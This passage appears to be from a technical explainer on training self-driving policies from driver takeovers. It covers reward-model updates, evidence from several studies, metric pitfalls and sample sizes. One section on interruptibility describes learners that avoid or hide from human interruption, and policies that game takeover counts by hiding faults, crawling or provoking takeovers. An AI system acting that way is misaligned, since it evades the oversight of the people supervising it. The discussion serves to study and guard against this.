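Refitting from scratch removes whatever r₁ had wrongly learned, but it takes more computing and needs all the old data still worth keeping. Fine-tuning trains r₁ further on recent takeovers. This takes less computing, but the model can lose what it learned about situations missing from the recent data.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a reward model while a robot arm was learning. The model used camera images to detect whether the arm had completed its task, and an operator confirmed successes. In a candy-pushing task, the scene changed twice during training. At the end, the updated model matched the operator's confirmations about 96% of the time, compared with about 46% for the original model without updates and 50% for guessing.

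The comparison is from a single run. The updated model may have trained on some of the test frames, so 96% is probably too high. The experiment is good evidence that a frozen model can fail in unfamiliar situations, but the changes were in the scene's appearance, so it doesn't test whether updating helps when people's expectations change.

Three of their safeguards would also be useful for a fleet:

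- The model's own predictions never become positive labels. For driving, this means that a predicted takeover must not enter the data as a real one, or the model would confirm its own errors.
- A new model replaces the old one only if it scores above 92% on held-out data, averaged over the two classes.
- Each accepted update moves the deployed model's weights only 10% of the way to the new ones. If the new weights stayed the same, 48% of the old ones would remain after seven updates.

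Slow mixing limits the damage from a bad batch of data, but it also delays urgent corrections. If the acceptance test's held-out data consists of 900 old approaches and 100 new ones, a model that correctly predicts 2% for the current car will look much worse than the old model, so the test data has to come mostly from the new version.

Robot researchers can refit a reward model very often because an operator can correct a wrong label immediately. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes retraining the reward classifier whenever corrected labels arrive, since a classifier with 95% precision in offline tests can still make many mistakes in use. Takeovers of a car that drives well are much rarer than these corrections, so refitting its reward model once per software version is more realistic.

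Engineers could also refit the reward model without waiting for new human feedback. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between improving a language model and improving its reward model. It treats the newer policy's answer as the better one in each pair and uses the old reward model's scores to filter out doubtful pairs. It also selects each new policy by comparing it with the last one on a fixed validation set. This would be risky for a car, because if an update made the driving worse and the validation set didn't reveal it, the reward model would learn to prefer the worse driving.

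### Adding the software version or the driver's expectations

If the reward model takes the software version as an input, it can learn a takeover rate of 30% for π₁ and 2% for π₂ from the same dataset. It can still use data from both versions to learn what they have in common, such as drivers' dislike of hitting the kerb.

It is hard to know how widely to apply a difference between versions. Going from 30% to 2% divides the odds of a takeover by 21, and a simple model might apply that factor everywhere. At a junction where drivers took over from π₁ 10% of the time, it would predict about 0.5% for π₂, even if the update only changed braking behind lorries. The version input also doesn't help predict reactions to π₃ during π₃'s training, because nobody has driven with it yet.

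Korkmaz and Bıyık model the person's expectations directly. MILE trains one neural network as the robot's policy and a second one, the mental model, to represent what the person expects the robot to do. They assume that people choose an action exponentially more often the higher its value, which gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s),

where π_h is the person's own policy. This replaces the values in the takeover formula with probabilities, so the method needs no separate reward.

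Suppose a driver would brake early for the lorry with a probability of 60% and late with a probability of 5%. The difference in value is ln 12, or 2.48. With an effort of c = 1, a driver who wants to brake early takes over:

- 93% of the time if they expect the car to brake late
- 60% of the time if they think early and late braking are equally likely
- 16% of the time if they expect it to brake early.

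Only the driver's expectations differ between these cases.

Training uses two losses. The first compares predicted takeovers with real ones and adjusts both networks. The second raises the probability of the person's corrections and adjusts only the policy, which is also used in place of π_h. After each round of supervised attempts, Korkmaz and Bıyık add the new records to the old ones and train both networks further.

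They tested this on a robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. The first policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not do it. After four rounds of three attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods they compared it with improved little, if at all. Two simulated tasks ran for 20 rounds of one attempt each. Within ten rounds, the policy succeeded as often as the program supervising it, and it later succeeded more often.

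Ten people also supervised the real arm, taking over for 30–40% of the steps. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a plain neural network trained on the earlier rounds. This supports modelling the decision to take over, but it doesn't show how much the mental model helped, because MILE also differs from the plain network in other ways.

The participants' expectations were up to date because they watched three attempts by the first policy before they started and saw the new policy after each round of training. A car company's customers usually have to drive the car to find out what an update changed. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their method assumes people have an accurate mental model of the robot and considers only the current situation, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

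After repeated updates, the mental model averages what people expected of several policies, because it trains on the records from every round and its only input is the situation. Adding the policy version as an input could fix this. The researchers also choose a fixed value for the effort c, so if drivers become more tolerant and take over less often, the method has to attribute the drop to something else, such as drivers expecting better driving.

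### Rescoring the stored data

Engineers can replace the scores that r₁ gave to logged steps with scores from r₂, because r₁'s scores are only estimates. They should never change the record of whether the driver took over, which is a fact.

If engineers refit the reward model but don't update the stored scores, a value network trained on those scores still learns an average reward of −0.272 for holding speed.

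Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave stored rewards unchanged to give the value network a stable history. This makes sense in their experiment because the original model had mostly agreed with the operator until the scene changed. Keeping old rewards would not work for anticipation, where the old score was right for π₁ but is wrong for π₂. If the reward model takes the policy version as an input, engineers should rescore every stored step as if the latest version had been driving.

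Rescoring changes all of the value network's targets at once, so the network needs retraining too. Rescoring also spreads any error in r₂ over the entire dataset. Before training on the new scores, engineers could review the steps whose scores changed the most.

### Using several models to detect unfamiliar driving

Engineers can fit several reward models to the same data and penalise driving on which they disagree. In the earlier example, the recorded gaps of 0.5 and 1 metre had costs of 1 and 0.25. The line 1.75 − 1.5x fits both points exactly, but so does the curve 0.25/x². The two models agree where there is data and disagree elsewhere:

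| Gap | Line | Curve | Average plus difference | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 m | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | −2.00 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 1 |

The average alone is −0.98 for a gap of 2.5 metres, so the car would still move out much too far. Adding the difference between the models keeps the car at 1 metre, but also prevents it from choosing the best gap, 1.5 metres. The penalty prevents a bad mistake until new data arrives, and engineers can use the disagreement between the models to decide where to collect that data.

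If both models were straight lines, they would agree on −2 and the method would detect nothing. Models fitted to takeovers from π₁ would also all predict that holding speed provokes a takeover 30% of the time, so disagreement between models does not reveal anticipation or a change in the driver.

*Uncertainty Guided Never Ending Learning to Drive* (2024) used a group of models to estimate uncertainty while training a driving policy on unlabelled road data. It did not fit a reward to takeovers, so it supports this use only indirectly.

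### The 2026 fleet study: an old scorer with limited influence

Ren and colleagues kept their scoring model fixed after training it and limited what it could change. Their 11,162 takeover segments contained about four million usable frames. The car's planner proposes 32 paths ten times a second, each covering the next six seconds, and drives along the one it ranks highest. For each moment in the log, they built 134 candidate paths:

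- the 32 paths proposed by a frozen copy of the deployed model
- three random variations of each of these
- the path that the car actually took, including any driving by the human
- five versions of that path in which the later driving starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier.

If p(t) is the recorded position t seconds from now, shifting the path by Δ seconds gives

p(t + Δ) − p(Δ).

The subtraction makes the shifted path start where the car is now. If the driver's path starts to go round the lorry after two seconds, a shift of 1.5 seconds makes it do so after half a second. Ren and colleagues kept a shifted path only if its starting speed and direction were within 5 m/s and 30 degrees of the car's. These limits are loose, and some shifted paths left the road, so the scorer had to be accurate enough to avoid selecting them.

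They trained the scorer with two losses. The first rewards it for giving the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path, with the recorded path itself excluded. In the six seconds before a takeover, this loss counts only a tenth as much as elsewhere. The second loss applies only in those six seconds:

ln(1 + e^(s_rec − s_alt)).

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path, and s_alt summarises the alternatives' scores as the logarithm of their average exponential. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores 1 higher than the alternatives and 0.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training therefore pushes the scorer to rate the recorded path below the alternatives as a group, without a label for which alternative was right.

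On 15,202 frames of expert driving, the scorer chose paths that were on average 1.56 metres from the expert's. The average was 1.75 metres without the second loss and 5.00 metres for a random choice. The closest candidates averaged 0.33 metres from the expert's path, so the scorer still made substantial errors.

Ren and colleagues then used the scorer to correct the training data. They changed only paths from the six seconds before a takeover, replacing a recorded path with the highest-scoring candidate if that candidate scored more than 0.1 higher. This replaced about 34% of those paths. They then trained only the planner's final layers to copy the resulting paths.

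For comparison, they trained the same layers directly against the scorer. They calculated how a small change in each planned path would alter its score, and adjusted the planner to raise the score.

| Method | All scenes | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.87% | 40.82% | 42.55% |
| Direct imitation of the logs | 75.30% | 38.78% | 63.83% |
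| Training against the frozen scorer | 77.34% | 36.73% | 70.21% |
| Target refinement | 81.60% | 51.02% | 72.34% |

In closed-loop tests on 587 scenes, target refinement succeeded in 25 more scenes than training against the frozen scorer. Ren and colleagues suggest that the changing policy produced paths unlike those the scorer had trained on, which may have made the scorer less reliable.

The results for passing an obstacle, the manoeuvre in the lorry example, fit this explanation. Of the five kinds of scene, this is the only one in which the model trained against the scorer did worse than the deployed model. But there were only about 49 such scenes, and the difference was two scenes.

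The experiment does not isolate the cause, because Ren and colleagues did not test a refitted scorer. The two methods also differ in more than the paths that the scorer judges. Target refinement can copy the driver's correction at an earlier time. With only the half-second shift available instead of all five shifts, its success rate fell to 75.25% on a nearly identical set of scenes, below the 77.34% for direct training against the scorer. Direct training may also have exploited the scorer's errors on familiar paths.

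Limiting the scorer's influence helped a little. When the scorer could replace a path at any time during automated driving and by any margin, it replaced about 78% of the paths before takeovers, and success was 79.36%. Under the stricter rule, success on the same scenes was 81.39%. Neither figure comes from a second round, because the researchers did not deploy the new policy and collect its takeovers. Other traffic in the tests followed its recorded movements, so it could not react to the car.

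### Repeating the update

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repeatedly update the driving policy of autonomous buses on fixed routes. It copies human corrections instead of fitting a reward model. The buses upload their disengagements and a server trains a new policy, which the buses receive only if it passes tests on both ordinary driving and past disengagements. Otherwise, the buses keep the old policy and collect more data.

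Their filter is also relevant to reward models. They replayed the recorded disengagements in a simulator and kept the 756 in which the original policy consistently failed. If a company repeated this with each new policy, it could drop old cases that the car now handles well. The filter does not depend on how drivers feel about the current car, but it can only find faults that the simulator reproduces and checks for.

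The server then creates variations of each case. In the safe ones, it slightly changes the bus's position and speed or removes traffic that does not affect the decision. In the unsafe ones, it may insert a slow vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision. Training makes the policy's internal representation of the original case resemble that of the safe variation and differ from that of the unsafe one. An extra loss term keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

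On more than 2,500 scenarios based on past disengagements, this raised the overall score from 44.56 to 69.66. Training directly on the disengagements, without the variations, reached 51.53. Yang and colleagues describe the improvement as 48.6%, but their scores show a 56% improvement over the original policy and 35% over direct training. They also don't say whether the 756 training cases were among the test scenarios. Although the method is designed to be repeated, they report only one update, so their results don't show whether further updates would bring more gains.

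*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports nine rounds of deployment and fine-tuning in real-world navigation tests. When an obstacle vehicle cut in, the expert usually took over and stopped abruptly. Over the rounds, the policy learned to pass behind the vehicle instead, so repeated updates can improve on the human's correction, at least in one staged situation.

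Haohan Yang and colleagues address continual updating in *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Nature Communications, 2026). Ren and colleagues cite this paper for the idea that takeover records can be used to train a deployed model further on its own road experience.

Repeated updates can also make a car worse. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, updated two existing driving planners on seven groups of recorded human driving, one group after another. They used no takeovers and no reward model, but a team that retrains its policy or fine-tunes its reward model on the latest data faces the same risk of forgetting. The table gives closed-loop scores, where higher is better, from their main set of runs:

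| Update | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| None (deployed version) | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Retraining all the weights | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Training small added modules | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| The same, with some data from earlier groups mixed in | 0.454 | 0.828 |

Mixing in old data helped both planners. Even with at most 3,072 old samples stored, it kept Diffusion Planner from collapsing when the most damaging group came last. But none of the 24 updates in the core tests measurably improved on the deployed version. On a larger set of scenes, even the update with the best-looking result in the table scored slightly lower than the deployed version (0.820 against 0.851). Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss but did not beat the deployed version.

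Li, Mao and colleagues also show how an acceptance test can favor a worse planner. Six of the 12 updated versions of PlanTF matched recorded human driving more closely than the deployed version did, but all 12 scored lower than it when driving in simulation. They recommend comparing each update with the deployed version in closed-loop tests and counting the scenes that the deployed version passed but the update fails. Across the 12 PlanTF updates, 146 passes became failures and 56 failures became passes.

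### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Causes it addresses | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect new takeovers and refit | Unfamiliar situations and exploited errors | Anticipation, if old takeovers dominate the data | Simulated tasks and robots, including LaND's single round of fine-tuning |
| Reduce the weight of old takeovers | Anticipation | Rare faults that only the old data contains | No direct test with takeovers |
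| Model the driver's expectations | Anticipation | Changes in tolerance, and drivers with wrong expectations | Tests of MILE on a robot arm, without a separate test of the mental model |
| Penalise disagreement between models | Unfamiliar situations and some exploited errors | Errors that all the models share | Indirect |
| Limit what the scorer can change | Unfamiliar situations and exploited errors | Errors in the scores that it still uses | One round in the study by Ren and colleagues |
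| Replay fixed clips | Driver change | Inattention on the road | No test of changes over time |

Refitting alone would build drivers' laxer standards into the new model, but engineers could use the clips to adjust for this. If drivers would now take over in 45 clips instead of 60, engineers can estimate how many takeovers there would have been under the earlier standard by multiplying the 22 observed by 60/45, which gives about 29. This works only if drivers have relaxed their standards equally for every type of fault. If they now accept slow starts but still brake for every lorry, engineers need a separate factor for each type.

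## Checking whether fewer takeovers means better driving

Suppose drivers took over from π₁ once per 1,000 km and take over from π₂ once per 2,000 km. This would be reasonable evidence that π₂ drives better if engineers hadn't trained it to avoid takeovers. Driving better is only one way to avoid them. Knox and colleagues connect problems of this kind with Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

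The count can fall without better driving in at least four ways:

| Why the count falls | What happens on the road | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive caution | The car crawls past parked vehicles and waits for very large gaps | Lower speeds, longer journeys, queues behind the car |
| Smooth driving that hides a hazard | The car drifts or closes in so gently that the driver notices late | Small gaps and short times to collision in stretches without a takeover |
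| Drivers who have stopped watching | The faults continue, but nobody reacts | Eye-tracking records, later takeovers, collisions |
| Easier roads | Drivers use the system mostly where it rarely fails | Separate takeover rates for each type of road |

Caution is the easiest of these to detect because the car records its own speed, but measuring takeovers per hour can hide it. A car that needs one takeover per 1,000 km needs one every 20 hours at 50 km/h but only one every 40 hours at 25 km/h, so the slower car would look twice as good. Counting accelerator presses also helps detect caution. In the speed-control system that Schwager and colleagues studied, a press overrides the system only until the driver releases the pedal, so counting only full switches to manual driving would miss many cases where the driver found the car too slow.

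### Hidden hazards, inattentive drivers and easy roads

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested how people respond to gentle steering errors in a simulator. Participants supervised a car on a bend, and its steering went wrong without warning at some point in each 15-second trial. For every extra second the car would have taken to leave the road, people took over about 0.64 seconds later. They still had more time to spare after a gentle error than after a sharp one, and the car left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But about 14% of trials, mostly those with gentle errors, ended before the driver took over. A policy can therefore reduce its takeover count by making its errors more gradual, which is an improvement only if the driver notices in time. The participants in this study knew that an error was likely and had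 little else to look at.

Real drivers can miss much more obvious hazards. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated crashes involving Tesla's older Autopilot system. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) includes 109 frontal crashes with enough data to show how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures cover only crashes, so they don't show how often drivers in general stop watching.

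A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would catch only some of these cases. In Victor's *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 76 people supervised a very reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a bag. Of these drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected their car to deal with it.

Road type matters because people take over more where driving is riskier. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found this in a simulator, although every participant did the low-risk drive before the high-risk one, so the order may have contributed. A shift towards easier roads can even hide a decline:

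| | π₁ | π₂ |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 takeovers in 10,000 km | 10 takeovers in 4,000 km |
| Motorway | 2 takeovers in 10,000 km | 4 takeovers in 16,000 km |
| Total per 1,000 km | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In this example, the overall rate falls by 36%, although π₂ needs 25% more takeovers per kilometre on both types of road. Engineers can correct for the different mix of roads by applying π₂'s rates to π₁'s distances, which gives 1.375 takeovers per 1,000 km. Randomly assigning the two versions to cars during the same weeks is better because it also balances the weather and the drivers. Random assignment can't correct for drivers who become inattentive because of how π₂ drives.

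### Does the car gain a reason to prevent takeovers?

AI safety researchers worry more generally that a machine that loses reward when people interrupt it may learn to prevent the interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk outside, carrying boxes then earns only 0.5 on average, so the shutdowns teach the robot to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

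Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it ends up behaving as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on how it calculates values. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move their estimates of an action's value towards

- Q-learning: r + γ × the value of the best next action
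- Sarsa: r + γ × the value of the next action actually taken.

Suppose the car's best next action is worth 10, but the driver always takes over and brakes, which is worth 4. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning's target is 9 and Sarsa's is 3.6. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid places where the driver takes over, while Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the interrupter's action.

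The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. To allow this, the learner must sometimes ignore the stop button early in training and obey it more reliably as training continues, which no car company could accept in a brake pedal.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other ways of overriding a machine's actions. Methods that try out whole policies and keep the one with the highest total reward adapt to overrides in any way that increases that reward. They can favour policies that avoid triggering an override, or that put the machine in situations with less oversight, for example by hiding from the supervisor.

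These results do not apply to a car trained with a penalty for takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward for the task and that interruptions are not part of it. A reward of −1 for each takeover breaks the second assumption, so even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid takeovers. RLIF and similar methods use the penalty for this purpose.

The policies described here control only the steering, throttle and brakes. If the driver's pedals and wheel always override the system, the policy cannot learn to disable them. It can still affect whether the driver wants to use them, by driving well, slowly, or in a way that hides its errors. Training favours whatever led to fewer takeovers, so the policy can learn this behaviour without any plan to deceive the driver. The worry therefore applies to such a car in a weaker form.

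The company can change the controls, however. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched off its automatic steering when they did. Competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. There is no sign that Tesla chose this design to reduce takeovers, but a company that judged its steering feel, warnings and displays by the number of takeovers would have a reason to make taking over harder.

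A car could also learn to seek takeovers instead of avoiding them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as a machine that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. Suppose a car loses 0.05 points for every step and 1 point for a takeover, which also ends the training run. With 100 steps to go and no reward for arriving, driving on loses 5 points, so the car does better by provoking a takeover at once.

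### How much driving a comparison needs

Even an honest takeover count needs a lot of driving. If takeovers happen independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n.

After 3,000 km without a takeover, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the takeover rate is below about 1 per 1,000 km, but the car may still need takeovers.

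Comparing two versions takes much longer. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives an approximate formula for the distance each version has to cover:

n = 4 / (√λ₁ − √λ₂)².

The 4 comes from a convenient property of random counts, which is that the square root of the count has a variance of about 1/4 whatever the average is. The difference between two such square roots then has a variance of 1/2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the expected difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations, and 2.8² × 1/2 is 3.92. For rates of 1 per 1,000 km and 1 per 2,000 km,

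n = 4 / (√0.001 − √0.0005)² = 4 / (0.03162 − 0.02236)² ≈ 46,600 km.

Each version has to drive that far. Over that distance, the worse one would have about 47 takeovers on average and the better one about 23. One test car averaging 50 km/h for eight hours a day would need almost four months per version. A hundred customers who each drive 50 km a day would need nine or ten days.

| Comparison | Distance per version |
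|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 km against 1 per 2,000 km | 46,600 km |
| The same, plus one routine takeover per 1,000 km in both versions | 111,000 km |
| 1 per 10,000 km against 1 per 20,000 km | 466,000 km |
| 1 per 1,000 km against 0.9 per 1,000 km | 1.5 million km |

Routine takeovers, such as those for parking, more than double the required distance in the second row because they add random variation but no information about faults. Filtering them out well therefore reduces the driving needed for the comparison as well as improving the reward. If nervous drivers triple the variance, the required distance also triples, to about 140,000 km in the simplest case. The third row shows that improvements get harder to prove as the car gets better.

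### Measures that do not depend on takeovers

A large enough sample shows that the count fell, but not why, so engineers need measures that the policy was not trained on.

Collisions are the most obvious measure of better driving, but they are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Minor collisions are more common but harder to count. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

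Collisions also depend on the driver, who prevents some by taking over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver can make a car look worse on miles per disengagement and better on miles per collision, so the two figures are more useful together. For example, if takeovers halve and collisions rise, drivers are probably missing faults.

Tesla compares collisions in its cars when FSD is in use with collisions when they are driven manually, and says the safety benefit is clear. This comparison uses the same kinds of car and the same recording system. But owners choose where to switch FSD on, and they supervise it, so the result reflects the software and the driver together. Tesla's comparison with the US average has a further problem. Official data do not split collisions between highways and other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimated the split from its own manually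 driven cars.

Closed-loop tests need far less driving. Engineers can set aside some takeovers before fitting the reward, then rebuild those scenes as in the study by Ren and colleagues and test the new policy in them. They should set aside whole places and drivers, since two clips of the same lorry are almost the same test. They should also score outcomes such as collisions and progress, because a score from the reward model would repeat its errors. The main gap is that old takeovers show where π₁ failed, so they can miss new failures in π₂. For example, if π₂ pulls out in front of vans, a test set full of takeovers for late braking will not reveal it.

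Blind ratings can fill that gap. Reviewers watch stretches from both versions in which nobody took over, without knowing which version was driving, and mark any faults. Columbia University's formula for comparing two proportions is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. If 10% of π₁'s passes by parked vehicles contain a fault and 5% of π₂'s do, reviewers need about 444 clips from each version. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, they need about 4,800. The clips should show measured gaps and speeds, because smooth driving that reassured the driver can reassure a reviewer too.

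Companies can also ask drivers how satisfied they are, which covers behaviour that drivers disliked but didn't bother to correct. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, however, because a driver who never noticed a hazard has no reason to complain about it.

### A test group for a car that learns from corrections

In February 2026, Schwager and colleagues reported one of the few experiments that measured both drivers' satisfaction and how much they intervened. After each drive with the speed-control system, an algorithm moved the driver's pedal corrections slightly earlier, averaged them with the system's planned speed and smoothed the result. The system then used the new speed profile at the same places on the next drive. The algorithm copied changes to the set speed directly and used no reward model, so the study tests learning from corrections in general rather than methods that fit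 a reward.

The 43 participants regularly used driver assistance. They drove a 4.5 km rural route in a simulator on a moving platform, first with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one. With each system, they made two drives in which they could intervene and one in which they could not, then filled in questionnaires. The adaptive system had already learned from their second drive with the ordinary one.

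| | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Share with a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

The drop in interventions is more convincing because satisfaction rose too. Of the 43 participants, 34 were more satisfied with the adaptive system, six were less satisfied and three gave the same score. Forty preferred its speed profile. Several who liked the profile but rated the system lower overall said it didn't explain what it was doing. The final drive without interventions was sensible because participants had to experience everything the system had learned before they rated it.

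All participants drove the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They also knew that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way, and the whole session lasted only an hour. The algorithm also learned from accidental interventions, which the affected participants found irritating to undo.

The study did not measure safety. The ordinary system never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive one could if the driver had pressed the accelerator there before. A driver who likes to speed would then intervene less and be more satisfied when the car exceeds the limit.

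### Sanity checks for the reward

Engineers can also examine the reward before they train anything on it. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. A reward that fails one of the first four has a definite problem, while failing one of the last four is a warning. Here they are for a reward of −1 per takeover and 0.01 per metre driven:

| Check | Result for the takeover reward |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Partly, since a takeover is a sign of danger or annoyance and not the harm itself |
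| Does it rank trips as people would? | No, it can rank a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable amount of risk? | No, it has no separate penalty for a crash |
| Can the policy exploit a loophole? | Yes, it can drive in circles to collect metres, or hide its faults |
| Is anything missing? | Harm to other road users, the law, and discomfort that the driver tolerates |
| Does it count anything twice? | It would if engineers added a penalty for hard braking, which also provokes takeovers |
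| Did engineers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, if they adjusted the penalty until takeovers fell |
| Is the description complete? | Only if it defines a takeover and gives the filter, discount factor, step length and end of a run |

The ranking check compares a car that crashes halfway through a trip with one that stays parked. On a 10 km trip, the crashing car earns 50 for the first 5 km and loses 1 if the driver takes over just before the impact, so it scores 49. If the driver is asleep and doesn't take over, it scores 50. The parked car scores 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher in both cases. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way did the same.

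Adding a crash penalty C fixes the ranking if C is large enough, and the risk check shows how large it must be. The car earns 10 per kilometre, so driving and staying parked are equally good when it crashes once every C/10 km. With a penalty of 1,000, which is 1,000 times the takeover penalty, the car breaks even at one crash every 100 km. Raising that to a million kilometres per crash takes a penalty of 10 million. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

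One objection is that a huge penalty teaches an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest either starting with a policy that already drives well, which a production car has, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training.

Engineers can apply the same checks to a fitted reward model by scoring made-up trips and looking for absurd rankings. Knox and colleagues also argue that the true reward defines the task and should not change with the policy, whereas a reward learned from takeovers does change. When a reward is used to guide training, they advise defining the true reward separately and reporting both scores. For a fleet, the separate score could combine collisions, journey time, traffic offences and passenger comfort. If π₂ improves on the takeover score but not on the separate score, the engineers have a reason not to release it.
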